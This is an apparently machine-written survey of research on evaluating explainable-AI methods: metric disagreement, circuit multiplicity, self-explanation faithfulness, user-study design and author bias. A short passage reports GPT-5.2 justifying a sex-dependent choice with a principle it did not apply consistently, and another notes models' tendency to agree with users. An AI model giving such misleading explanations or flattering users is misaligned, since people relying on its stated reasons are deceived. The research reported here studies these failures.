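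On images, the faithfulness metrics passed this test in every setting for Expected Gradients, a relative of SHAP, but in only 56% of settings for LIME, 33% for Integrated Gradients and none for Occlusion. A study using only one or two metrics could therefore have ranked Occlusion almost anywhere. The overall level of disagreement varied little between networks or datasets. Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics and ranking the methods separately on each, because averaging raw scores hides disagreements.

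More recent results are mixed. Saifullah and colleagues tested 17 metrics on eight document datasets and found moderate to strong agreement among several faithfulness metrics, but judged two, infidelity and monotonicity, to be unreliable. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) introduces a metric that builds a predictor from an explanation and tests it on new cases. Its rankings of methods had a correlation of only 0.452 with those of faithfulness correlation, an established metric that checks whether attribution scores rise and fall with the effects of removing inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still advises using several metrics and reporting where they disagree. Even close agreement would be limited evidence that an explanation is true of the model, because metrics that all remove inputs in the same way can share an error.

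Explanation methods also disagree with one another. *Explanation Stability* cites a 2024 study of four real-world datasets in which LIME, a version of SHAP and Integrated Gradients frequently contradicted each other. Some of this disagreement can arise because the methods use different reference cases, but a refused applicant who sees only one attribution cannot know that.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that no test is right for every purpose, because a list of important inputs can mean more than one thing. It might mean that the output depends on those inputs, or that they would be enough to produce it. People have to work out which meaning applies from how they use the explanation, and then choose a test for that meaning.

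Their example is the American refusal letter, which must accurately describe the factors that the lender scored. The letter explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so they argue for comparing the applicant with somebody who only just qualified. Researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed a procedure that permits this, though their illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. The same objection applies to the invented lender's reference applicant, who has a score of 60. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how a letter should handle joint effects. Splitting them avoids double counting but can hide the correction that would help the applicant most.

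### Circuit explanations of GPT-2 small

Explanations based on a model's internal workings can also conflict. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether competent analysts using the same software on the same model would reach the same conclusion. The model was GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, and its task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna".

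An analyst looking for the circuit behind this behaviour has to make seven choices:

- how to search for the circuit
- what to put in place of the removed signals
- where any replacement signals come from
- which metric to use
- what threshold decides the circuit's size
- which wording of the prompts to use
- which random seed selects the prompts

Mahale took every option from published software and registered the analysis plan before the main run. The plan had 18,480 combinations of options, called specifications. A software error made one of the search options crash every time, which left 15,840 specifications. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, and the remaining 7,561 produced a claim.

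A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The program named the layers that contributed most (early, middle or late) and described the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed. Two specifications picked at random gave different statements in 73.2% of pairs. With nine different statements, the highest possible figure was about 89%. The most common statement, that a distributed circuit in the early layers was responsible, made up 41.1% of the claims. It contradicts the next most common, that a sparse circuit in the late layers was responsible, which made up 28.5%.

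Mahale checked whether a simple fix or a quirk of the design could explain the result.

| Comparison | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All claims | 73.2% |
| Every analyst uses the same metric | 59.4% |
| The statement names only the layers | 57.3% |
| The statement names only the layers, and the circuits are the same size | 27.1% |
| The same, for random circuits | 38.2% |

Circuit size accounts for much of the disagreement, but analysts would still name different layers in more than a quarter of pairs of same-sized circuits. The circuits were more consistent with each other than random circuits were, so they contain some information about the model, though a typical pair shared only 4% of its connections.

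Mahale found that different circuits succeeded and failed on the same examples barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This counts against the objection that the circuits may describe the same computation in different ways, because if they did, they should succeed and fail on the same examples.

For GPT-2 small and this task, a circuit explanation from one set of choices is weak evidence about where in the model the computation happens, because other published choices often lead to a conflicting answer. Mahale suggests that analysts report how many of the defensible specifications give the same statement, and accept the statement only if that share is high. The most lenient threshold in the study was 80%, about twice the share that the most common statement reached. Agreement at that level would show that the statement is stable across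 specifications, though it could still be false.

The study gave every combination of settings the same weight, whereas real analysts may favour a few popular ones, so the 73.2% does not estimate how often they disagree. The surviving claims are also skewed towards comprehensiveness, because the threshold rejected 0.3% of the specifications that used it and 77.9% of those that used sufficiency. The study does not show what the figure would be for another task or a larger model. Larger models have more parts in which circuits can differ, but Mahale considers the effect on the figure hard to predict. In August 2026, a replication on another small model, Pythia-160m, had a registered plan but no results.

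### Language models' explanations of themselves

People readily believe the explanations language models give, partly because the models are trained to write fluent, helpful text. *From Plausible to Actionable* adds that the models tend to agree with their users, who are more likely to accept an explanation that matches what they already thought.

The same paper argues that removal tests work poorly on these models. A model may still label a review as positive after the tester deletes every word that expresses an opinion, or it may refuse to answer because the text has become odd. It can also give different answers to the same prompt, or change its answer because of a missing comma. A tester therefore needs to repeat each test and to separate the effect of what an edit changed from the effect of making any edit.

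*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) included such a control. Small open models chose among several people or films with short profiles, then named one they had rejected and the missing fact that had counted against it. Rastogi asked again after adding a sentence with that fact to the profile, and in a separate run after adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length in the same place. If the stated reason influenced the choice, the missing fact should change more choices than the irrelevant sentence.

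It did so in one experiment with four options, where the odds ratio was 3.57, but not with three other models or with six options. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the profile the model had criticised changed more choices than adding it to one the model had not mentioned, and this result had the strongest statistical support. Without the control, this effect of location could have been mistaken for evidence of faithfulness. About 32% of the specific complaints were plainly false, because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. Rastogi also found that an early version of the scoring program had recorded the rejected option as the model's choice in 17.1% of the responses that could be checked. If left uncorrected, this error would have raised the number of significant results from four to six.

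Another test changes the explanation but not the question. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), the model answers with its explanation in context, rewrites the explanation to support another answer, and then answers again in a new session with the rewritten version. If the answer switches, the test counts the original explanation as faithful. But a model that follows whatever text it is given would also pass, even if its original explanation had nothing to do with its original answer.

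Results for self-explanations depend on the setting. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness varied with the model and the dataset. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* found that larger models gave more faithful explanations, and that explanations can become more plausible while becoming less faithful. One prompt, which guided the model with a rationale, led it to suggest edits that were smaller and closer to what people considered important, but less faithful.

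The broadest recent evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which covers 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of similar cases. With and without the explanation, five other models predicted a model's answer to one case from its answer to another that differed in at most two details. The measure of faithfulness is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

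normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 of a possible 30 points, or 33%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 36.5%. Gains varied by subject, from an average of 6% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. Some of the shortfall from 100% is unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer twice, but for the two models tested for this, perfect predictions of their usual answers would have brought gains of 78% and 91%.

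Most of this benefit came from information that another capable model could also provide. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The difference was consistent across all five model families, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its own decisions that another model's explanations lack.

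Between about 6% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, with the highest rates in the smallest models. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. The explanation fails the paired-case test because the principle applied equally to both versions. But most of the misleading explanations don't look like attempts to hide a bias. In predictions of people's income, they were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did.

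An average gain gives little assurance about any single explanation. Someone who has to rely on one can test it by changing the fact listed as decisive, then changing a fact it omits, and running the model several times on each version.

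## Testing whether the answer helps the person who asked

The lender's advice to ask for 10 thousand accurately reflects its formula, but the refused applicant might misread the advice, distrust it, or have already worked it out. Only an experiment with applicants can show whether the advice helps them.

### Designing a user study

Five choices determine what such a study can show:

- The participants should be people who have the question. Online volunteers can show whether the letter is readable, but they have no roof to repair and lose nothing by following bad advice.
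- The task should resemble what those people do with the answer. Here they would read the letter, then decide whether to apply again and with what figures.
- The outcome measure should be something that can go badly, such as whether the lender approves the new application. Researchers should choose it before they see any results, or they may settle on whichever measure happens to favour the explanation.
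- The groups should differ only in the letter they get. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group simply has higher incomes.
- The sample should be large enough to reveal the smallest difference that would matter.

A standard approximation for the size of each of two groups is

participants per group ≈ 12.4 × (spread / smallest difference worth finding)²

where the spread is the standard deviation of the participants' scores. The factor of 12.4 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. Halving the difference that the study must detect quadruples the number of people it needs.

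When a job has only a handful of experts, researchers can randomise the cases instead of the people, so that each expert handles some cases with explanations and some without. The result may not hold for other experts.

### Prediction, decisions and satisfaction

According to Paterakis and colleagues, user studies typically measure how well people perform a task, whether they know when to trust the model, or what they report about their own understanding and trust. A good result on one of these measures doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

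Asking people to predict a model's output, called forward simulation, tests whether they understand how the model behaves. A loan officer could learn to predict the scores from a lender's model perfectly and still make bad loans, because good decisions also require noticing when the model is wrong. Better decisions don't prove that the officer understands the model, since blindly following a good model would also improve them. An applicant can also be satisfied with a courteous letter that doesn't tell them what to do next.

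### What to compare the explanation with

The choice of comparison group matters as much as the outcome. A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but contains no information about the model, or none that the reader lacks. The lender could compare its full letter, with attributions and a counterfactual, against any of these:

| Comparison | What the applicant reads | What a better result for the full letter would show |
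|---|---|---|
| No explanation | "We have refused your application." | Getting an explanation helps, for whatever reason |
| Placebo | "We have refused your application because it did not meet our criteria." | The information in the letter helps |
| The model's score | "You scored 40 and needed 50." | The letter adds something to the score |
| A simpler method | "The most we could have approved is 10 thousand." | The extra detail is worth having |

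Many models also output a confidence score, such as a 90% probability of fraud, which serves the same purpose as the lender's 40 points. The score takes no extra work to produce, so an explanation that adds nothing to it is hard to justify as a decision aid.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes three earlier experiments with placebos, which had mixed results. In one, placebos strongly increased people's agreement with an AI classifier. In the other two, placebos raised trust or reduced suspicions of bias only when people thought a human was responsible.

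Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested placebo explanations with chess puzzles. Online participants practised two tactics with an assistant that recommended the best move whenever they made a mistake. One group got only the recommendation. A second group also got a placebo explanation that repeated what they already knew, such as "This move is the most advantageous". A third group instead got an informative explanation with the recommendation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". All participants then solved test puzzles without help. The score for each puzzle was 1 / √(moves × seconds), so two moves in 32 seconds earned 0.125.

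| Group | Average score in practice | Average score in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebo | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Informative explanation | 0.126 | 0.129 |

During the practice puzzles, the placebo group did significantly better than the group without explanations. In the test, the placebo group's average was lower than that of the group without explanations and significantly lower than that of the informative group. The practice results alone would have suggested that a sentence with no useful information helped people play chess.

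The informative group did better than the group without explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show whether good explanations are better than none. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves, so the result isn't evidence for any explainability method. They discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes, which may have removed some of the people who had learned least.

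Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups. The placebo group was no more satisfied than the group that got no explanations, despite the abstract's claim that most explanations raise satisfaction whatever their quality. The screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared, which may have irritated people. With only about 30 survey responses per group, the study could also have missed a moderate difference.

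A placebo can also show that a task is easier than it looks. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 online participants explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices, and asked which model was more accurate. On one version of the data, people who saw SHAP scores chose correctly 69.5% of the time, and people who saw random scores as a placebo did so 60.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Dinu and colleagues suspect that the placebo group chose the model with the lower displayed error, which was the right answer in six of the ten examples. Measured against the placebo instead of guessing, SHAP's advantage on this task falls from 19.5 points to 9.3.

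On a version of the data with fewer inputs, SHAP's advantage over the placebo shrank to 3 points, and two simple linear models that people could read directly did slightly better than SHAP. On the version with more inputs, the linear models did much worse, at 46.7% and 54.3%. A simpler method does well in some settings and poorly in others, so a researcher has to test it on the task in question.

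### Partly correct explanations

Developers try to raise explanations' scores on faithfulness tests, assuming that this will help people understand the model better. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by controlling how correct the explanations were.

Researchers showed 200 online participants a series of jagged lines that a simulated AI had classified as A or B. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained a planted peak or valley. The rest of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed a heatmap to find the right stretch. One group saw a heatmap centred exactly on that stretch. For the others, the researchers shifted the heatmap sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area covered the right stretch. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted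 the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who could state the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct, so incorrect explanations harm understanding. Accuracy didn't drop further between 70% and 55%, which Baer and colleagues interpret as a sign of a threshold. It may also be a floor effect, because people who are already close to the 50% expected from guessing can't get much worse.

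The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The average fell by 6.6 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7. The researchers had planned for a spread of 17.3 points and a difference of 8.6, for which the formula above gives 50 people per group. The actual spreads were 23.7 and 17.9 points, so they would have needed about 125 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6.6 points. Real methods could plausibly differ by 15 points in correctness, so it remains unclear whether users would notice the improvement from a better method.

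Even perfect heatmaps helped only some people. In the 100% group, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many others stayed near chance. Of those 23, only 12 could state the rule, nine described a wrong one, and two reported no pattern, so people can learn to predict a model's outputs without being able to explain them.

Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. 40% of those shown heatmaps that were 70% correct agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% of those shown heatmaps that were 55% correct, although both groups' predictions were barely better than guesses. Ratings tracked accuracy only in the group with fully correct heatmaps, and mainly among those who predicted well. A survey would therefore be least informative about the users whom the explanation didn't help.

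Every participant saw some heatmap, so the study can't show whether a misplaced heatmap is worse than no heatmap. It also used an artificial task so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge, whereas a doctor might notice that a heatmap highlights the wrong organ.

### Fraud analysts at work

Two studies of the same three professional fraud analysts come much closer to real conditions. The analysts work for an online retailer, whose model gives each order a risk score. The system automatically approves low-risk orders and declines high-risk ones, and the analysts decide on most of the rest. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) compared the analysts' decisions when they saw only the order, the order and its score, or the order, its score and an explanation. Each explanation listed the six inputs with the largest attributions, as calculated by LIME,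 a version of SHAP, or a similar method, TreeInterpreter.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with new orders and removed several simplifications:

- The 2021 sample was half fraudulent. The new one kept the actual rate of 15%.
- Analysts could previously only accept or reject an order. Now they could also pass it to a senior colleague, as they do at work.
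- The 2021 study counted correct decisions. The new one also measured the revenue lost through mistakes.
- The new study added two placebos, one that highlighted randomly chosen inputs and another that highlighted irrelevant details such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.
- Each condition now had 500 orders, up from 200 or 300.

The measure of lost revenue accounts for the different costs of mistakes. Under the values the researchers chose, blocking a legitimate $100 order costs the retailer $80 in lost present and future sales, while approving a fraudulent order of the same value costs $300. The measure divides the total cost of mistakes by the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought.

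| Shown with the order | Correct, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Correct, 2024 | Seconds, 2024 | Revenue lost, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
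| Score and random inputs | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| Score and irrelevant details | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the 2024 study, none of the explanations significantly changed accuracy or the amount of revenue lost compared with the score alone, and the placebo explanations did about as well as the real ones. SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by about 16 and 14 seconds per order. The score saved 28 seconds per order, mostly because analysts escalated fewer orders, and each escalation counted as ten extra minutes.

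Amarasinghe and colleagues call this a drastically different conclusion from the earlier one, and say the 2021 study found that explanations significantly improved accuracy. But in that study's preprint, accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 points higher with explanations than with the score alone, and the differences weren't significant. The analysts were most accurate when they saw only the order, without the score or explanations. Jesus and colleagues did conclude that explanations speed up decisions, but they were comparing them with the order alone. Decisions also look faster with explanations than with the order alone in the 2024 study. Neither study found that explanations made decisions significantly faster than the score alone did, so much of the change in the conclusion comes from the choice of baseline.

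The apparent gain in accuracy disappeared in 2024. The 2021 analysts had been right only 51% of the time with the score, no better than chance, so it was easy for the explanations to look good by comparison. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so we can't tell from their experiment which change removed the gain.

Accuracy was the wrong measure. Because 15% of the orders were fraudulent, an analyst who approved every order would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition, but would have let every fraud through. The score raised accuracy by nearly 6 points, mainly because analysts blocked fewer legitimate orders. Lost revenue stayed about the same because they still missed about half of the frauds.

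The analysts nevertheless felt better informed. They were sure of their decisions 12% of the time with the order alone and 24% with the score, and real explanations added more than 10 percentage points. They rated the placebo explanations as poor information, but made similar decisions with them as with the real ones.

Three analysts are too few to represent the profession, though they were the retailer's whole team for this work. They also saw the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP as the first explanation and the placebos last, so they may have learned to ignore explanations by the end. In interviews, they asked for information that a list of six inputs doesn't provide, such as how the highlighted inputs had figured in past decisions.

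In a 2018 trial of SHAP, five anaesthetists were better at anticipating low blood oxygen when they had the model's prediction and its explanation than when they had neither. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that the trial did not test the doctors with the prediction alone. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from the explanation.

Explanations can help people make decisions in some settings. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether texts were deceptive, and found that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their accuracy. People did poorly without explanations, so they had a lot of room to improve. The paper recommends first piloting a task without explanations to find out what people are missing, then choosing explanations that supply it.

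### When saliency maps help

The largest collection of results on a single kind of explanation is Müller's (2024) *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. Of the 47 studies that included a condition without maps, 55% found a benefit on at least one measure, 30% found a harm on at least one, and 70% found no effect on at least one. The figures overlap because one study can report all three results, and they don't measure how large the effects were.

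The task explains much of the variation:

| What people had to do | Usual result |
|---|---|
| Find out whether a model relies on an accidental clue | Maps helped most consistently |
| Learn how a model tells similar things apart, such as two kinds of leaf | Maps helped |
| Understand why a model confuses similar things, such as two species of fox | Maps did not help |
| Recognise everyday objects | No convincing benefit |
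| Make an expert judgement, such as a medical diagnosis | Usually no benefit |
| Learn to classify unfamiliar things, with maps as feedback during training | Maps helped in a later test |

Developers looking for an accidental clue need to know which part of a picture a model uses, and maps show this. But maps don't show how the model uses that part. With the two fox species, for example, the map for a correct answer looked almost the same as the map for a wrong one.

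Some of the benefits depended on weak comparisons. In one study where maps seemed to help people classify birds, the baseline was random guessing and the labels were generic names like "class 1", so the maps were the only information available. Maps made people more willing to agree with the model, even when it was wrong, and led some medical experts to see disease in normal images.

Newer work raises a problem with even the most favourable result. In the watermark experiments described earlier, Clark and colleagues found that maps highlight a watermark about equally whether or not the network learned to use it as a clue. A developer who sees the highlight and reports a bias may therefore be right only because the experimenters had planted one. One study in Müller's review found maps less helpful for establishing that a model did not rely on an artefact, which hints at the same problem. A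 fair test of bias detection should include models without the bias and count false alarms.

Baer and colleagues' experiment also shows that knowing where to look isn't enough for many people, even when the location is exactly right and the pattern is simple.

### How researchers usually run user studies

The more careful designs above are unusual. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies and found that most of the studies fell short on reproducibility, on discussing their limitations, and on comparing explanations with a baseline or a placebo. The participants and settings were also mostly unlike the real ones.

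Müller's smaller collection covers 68 studies of saliency maps. About 31% of them had no condition without maps. The share is probably higher in the field as a whole, because Müller excluded studies that didn't compare the maps with anything. Only 53% of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance. At least 62% recruited lay people, and 9% recruited experts in the subject of the images.

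These gaps mostly bias results in favour of explanations. Without a baseline, the measured benefit of an explanation includes what people could already do, and without a placebo, it includes the effect of being given any explanation. Unrepresentative participants could bias the result either way, since lay people may gain more from an explanation than experts do, or may not understand it.

### Sparse autoencoders and simpler tools for developers

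Developers who study a model's internal workings also need to compare their tools with simpler ones. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features, are supposed to help developers detect when a model is representing a concept and steer its behaviour. To steer with one, a developer picks a feature whose label matches the concept and holds its activity at a high value while the model generates text.

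Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a benchmark for this, with 500 concepts. For steering, the model gets an ordinary instruction, such as to write a poem, and the method under test has to work a concept such as baseball into the result. Another language model rates the text 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

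score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero, so a method can't succeed by making the model repeat "baseball" endlessly. The main result is in the paper's subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". These baselines include mentioning the concept in the prompt and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights.

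In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that this result was partly due to how the autoencoders were used. The features had been labeled automatically, and all of them were steered at the same strength. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags people had given their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, kept the best matches, and set the strength for each feature separately. With these changes, autoencoders on a version of Google's Gemma 2 model scored about the same on several forums as AxBench had reported for LoRA.

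Prompting still did better than autoencoders, although the paper's title says autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. The comparison with LoRA is also generous to the autoencoders, because LoRA's score comes from AxBench's own concepts, while the autoencoders were tested on concepts selected because a feature matched them well. Prompting scored higher on these selected concepts than on AxBench's, perhaps because the labels were simpler, and LoRA might have too. The results do suggest that better labels and settings can close much of the gap.

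A method that steers a model well also won't necessarily detect concepts well. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (November 2026) used AxBench's concepts to compare LoRA with another kind of trained add-on, called a shift adapter. The two steered almost equally well. At telling texts with a concept from texts without it, LoRA scored 0.686 and the shift adapter 0.571, where 0.5 is chance. The comparison didn't include autoencoders, so we don't know how well they would detect the same concepts, even though their steering scores have improved. The results of Korznikov and colleagues are not encouraging, since their partly random autoencoders matched known concepts almost as well as ordinary autoencoders did.

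A developer who only wants a poem about baseball should prompt the model for one. Jørgensen and Hansen accept this, and call steering with features a form of "controlled damage" to the model. They value steering with the autoencoder's features as a way to check explanations. If strengthening a feature makes the model write about baseball, that is causal evidence, which prompting cannot provide, that the feature's label is correct.

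*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a harder standard for researchers who promise practical benefits. Their methods should beat prompting and fine-tuning, work across different settings, and produce the intended effect without damaging the model's other abilities. The standard doesn't apply to exploratory research, which may prove useful later.

### Language models as stand-ins for participants

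To avoid the cost of user studies, researchers have begun to use language models to rate explanations instead. *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate explanations from five methods, including SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals. In the role of a machine-learning developer, data scientist, manager or end user, the model scored eight qualities from 1 to 7, including clarity, faithfulness and actionability (how much the explanation helps someone take the right next step). This produced 138,016 ratings, far more than a user study could feasibly collect.

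To check the ratings, the researchers asked 48 people to judge explanations of one prediction about whether a telephone customer would leave. The average human and model ratings had a correlation of 0.693 across 32 pairs, one for each combination of four text explanations and eight qualities. Much of that correlation could come from agreement about the qualities rather than the explanations. If people and the model both give high marks for clarity and low marks for actionability, the correlation can be high even if they disagree about which explanation is best.

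The correlations for single qualities suggest that people and the model sometimes disagree. For perceived simplicity and transparency, they ranked the four explanations identically. For clarity the correlation was 0.389, and for actionability it was −0.894, so the explanations the model considered most helpful for taking action were mostly the ones people considered least helpful. With only four explanations, these figures could easily change in a larger study. But actionability matters most to the lender's applicant, and there is so far no evidence that the model can judge it as people do.

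Even a language model that matched people perfectly would only reproduce their opinions, and the opinions of Baer's participants and the fraud analysts were often out of line with their performance. The faithfulness ratings have a similar weakness, since they barely correlated with the results of a removal test (−0.127).

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues present XAI-Arena as a way to screen explanations before testing them with people. The lender could use it to discard confusingly worded letters. To learn whether the remaining versions help anyone get a loan, the lender would still have to send them to refused applicants and count how many are later approved.

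## How far to trust authors who evaluate their own tools

Suppose the lender runs that experiment itself, on a letter its own staff designed. The staff want the letter to work, and they choose which applicants to include, what to compare the letter with, what counts as success and when to stop. Even if they make every choice in good faith, the result can make the letter look better than it is. Researchers who test an explainability method they invented are in the same position.

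### How an honest author overrates a tool

Boulesteix and Eugster (2012), in *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences*, explain how people who develop data analysis methods can end up favoring their own when they evaluate them. Authors may try a new method on several datasets and report the ones where it does best. They may also filter the inputs in a way that happens to suit it, or emphasize the metric on which it beats the others.

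Authors improve a method by trial and error, keeping the changes that raise its score on the datasets they test it on. The finished method therefore suits those datasets better than it will suit other people's.

Authors also give their own method more care. They look for a programming error when it does badly, but tend to accept a bad result from a rival method. They may also run the rival method on poor settings without noticing, because they know it less well.

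In explainability, authors often judge their tools' outputs by eye, which makes it easy to be generous. Someone who has spent a year on a saliency method knows what its maps are supposed to show, and may recognise the expected shape in a blurry map that a stranger would miss. If a paper has room for only four maps out of hundreds, its authors will probably pick clear ones.

Authors are also more likely to report an effect that isn't real if they test repeatedly and stop at the first significant result. Suppose the letter makes no difference, but the lender's staff test for an effect after every 100 applicants, up to 500, and stop as soon as they find a significant one. Each test alone has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of getting one by the fifth test is about 14%.

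### The best of ten comparisons

The effect of picking the best result is easy to calculate. Suppose a new method has no true advantage over an old one. Because of chance, its measured lead varies from one comparison to the next, following a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. Authors who run several independent comparisons and report only the best will on average report a lead of

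true advantage + c × standard deviation

where c depends on how many comparisons they ran.

| Comparisons run | c | Average lead in the best one | Chance that the best one shows a lead of 3 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 13% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 | 29% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 | 50% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 | 75% |

If a paper reports only the best of ten comparisons, a method with no true advantage will show a lead of about 3 points on average. A method with a true advantage of 1 point would show about 4, so selection also exaggerates real improvements. Comparisons often share data, which makes their results correlated and the exaggeration smaller. If every pair of the ten had a correlation of 0.5, the method with no advantage would show an average lead of 2.2 points.

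Repeating the winning comparison on new data removes the effect, because the lead then equals the true advantage on average. Reporting all ten comparisons also works, because their average has a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points if they are independent.

### Evidence from other computational fields

Researchers have measured these effects in statistics, bioinformatics and machine learning. None of the studies in this part is about explainability.

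In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) took a published comparison of 13 ways to predict cancer patients' survival on 18 datasets and varied four choices open to researchers: which datasets to include, how to measure performance, what to do when a method failed to give a result, and how to combine results across datasets. This produced 288 rankings. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one ranking, and four others got as high as second. The remaining method, which uses no information about individual patients, got as high as third.

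An honest researcher would not search all 288 rankings for a favourable one, so the team also simulated a gradual drift towards one. They went through the four decisions in turn, each time keeping the option that most helped a chosen method. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best rank among the 288, three more came within one place of it, and 11 of the 13 needed at most two changes.

Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, tested how methods perform outside their authors' own evaluations. For each of two tasks, they took two methods, reproduced each paper's results, and then tested each method with the other paper's datasets, rival methods and measures of success. One task was sorting cancer patients into groups by molecular data, which counts as a success if the groups differ in survival or other clinical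 features. The other was finding genes whose activity differs between two conditions.

| Method | Task | With its own authors' design | With the other authors' design |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Patient groups | Clear winner, with significant survival differences on 25 of 34 datasets | Among the three worst for survival differences |
| NEMO | Patient groups | Good, with a smaller lead | Still first, on 16 of 34 datasets |
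| SFMEB | Genes | Best in 13 of 15 settings | Worst in 17 of 24 settings |
| MBCdeg | Genes | Good, with occasional failures | Worst in 10 of 15 settings |

Three of the four methods did worse, mainly because the datasets changed. Even small differences in the data could matter. PINSPlus's 34 cancer types included all ten in NEMO's design, and PINSPlus had found significant survival differences for nine of those ten when its own authors prepared the data.

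Nießl and colleagues reran the authors' code and reproduced all four original conclusions, so the drop did not come from false reporting. The experiment covered only four methods, with one new design for each, so it can't show how common such drops are. But three of the methods did poorly in their new designs even though their original results were reproducible, which shows that reproducing a paper's numbers is a different check from testing its claim elsewhere. The fourth method, NEMO, held up in its new design, and its authors had taken their test design from a comparison study they had already published.

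*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a review posted in November 2026 by Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, gives a larger count. SMOTE is a technique for data in which one class is rare, such as fraud among ordinary purchases. It creates artificial examples of the rare class by blending real ones. In 68 of the 69 studies that proposed a method in this area, the researchers ranked their own method best, though in 41 of those 68 they stated some exception. Because nearly all of them made this claim, it does not help a reader choose between methods.

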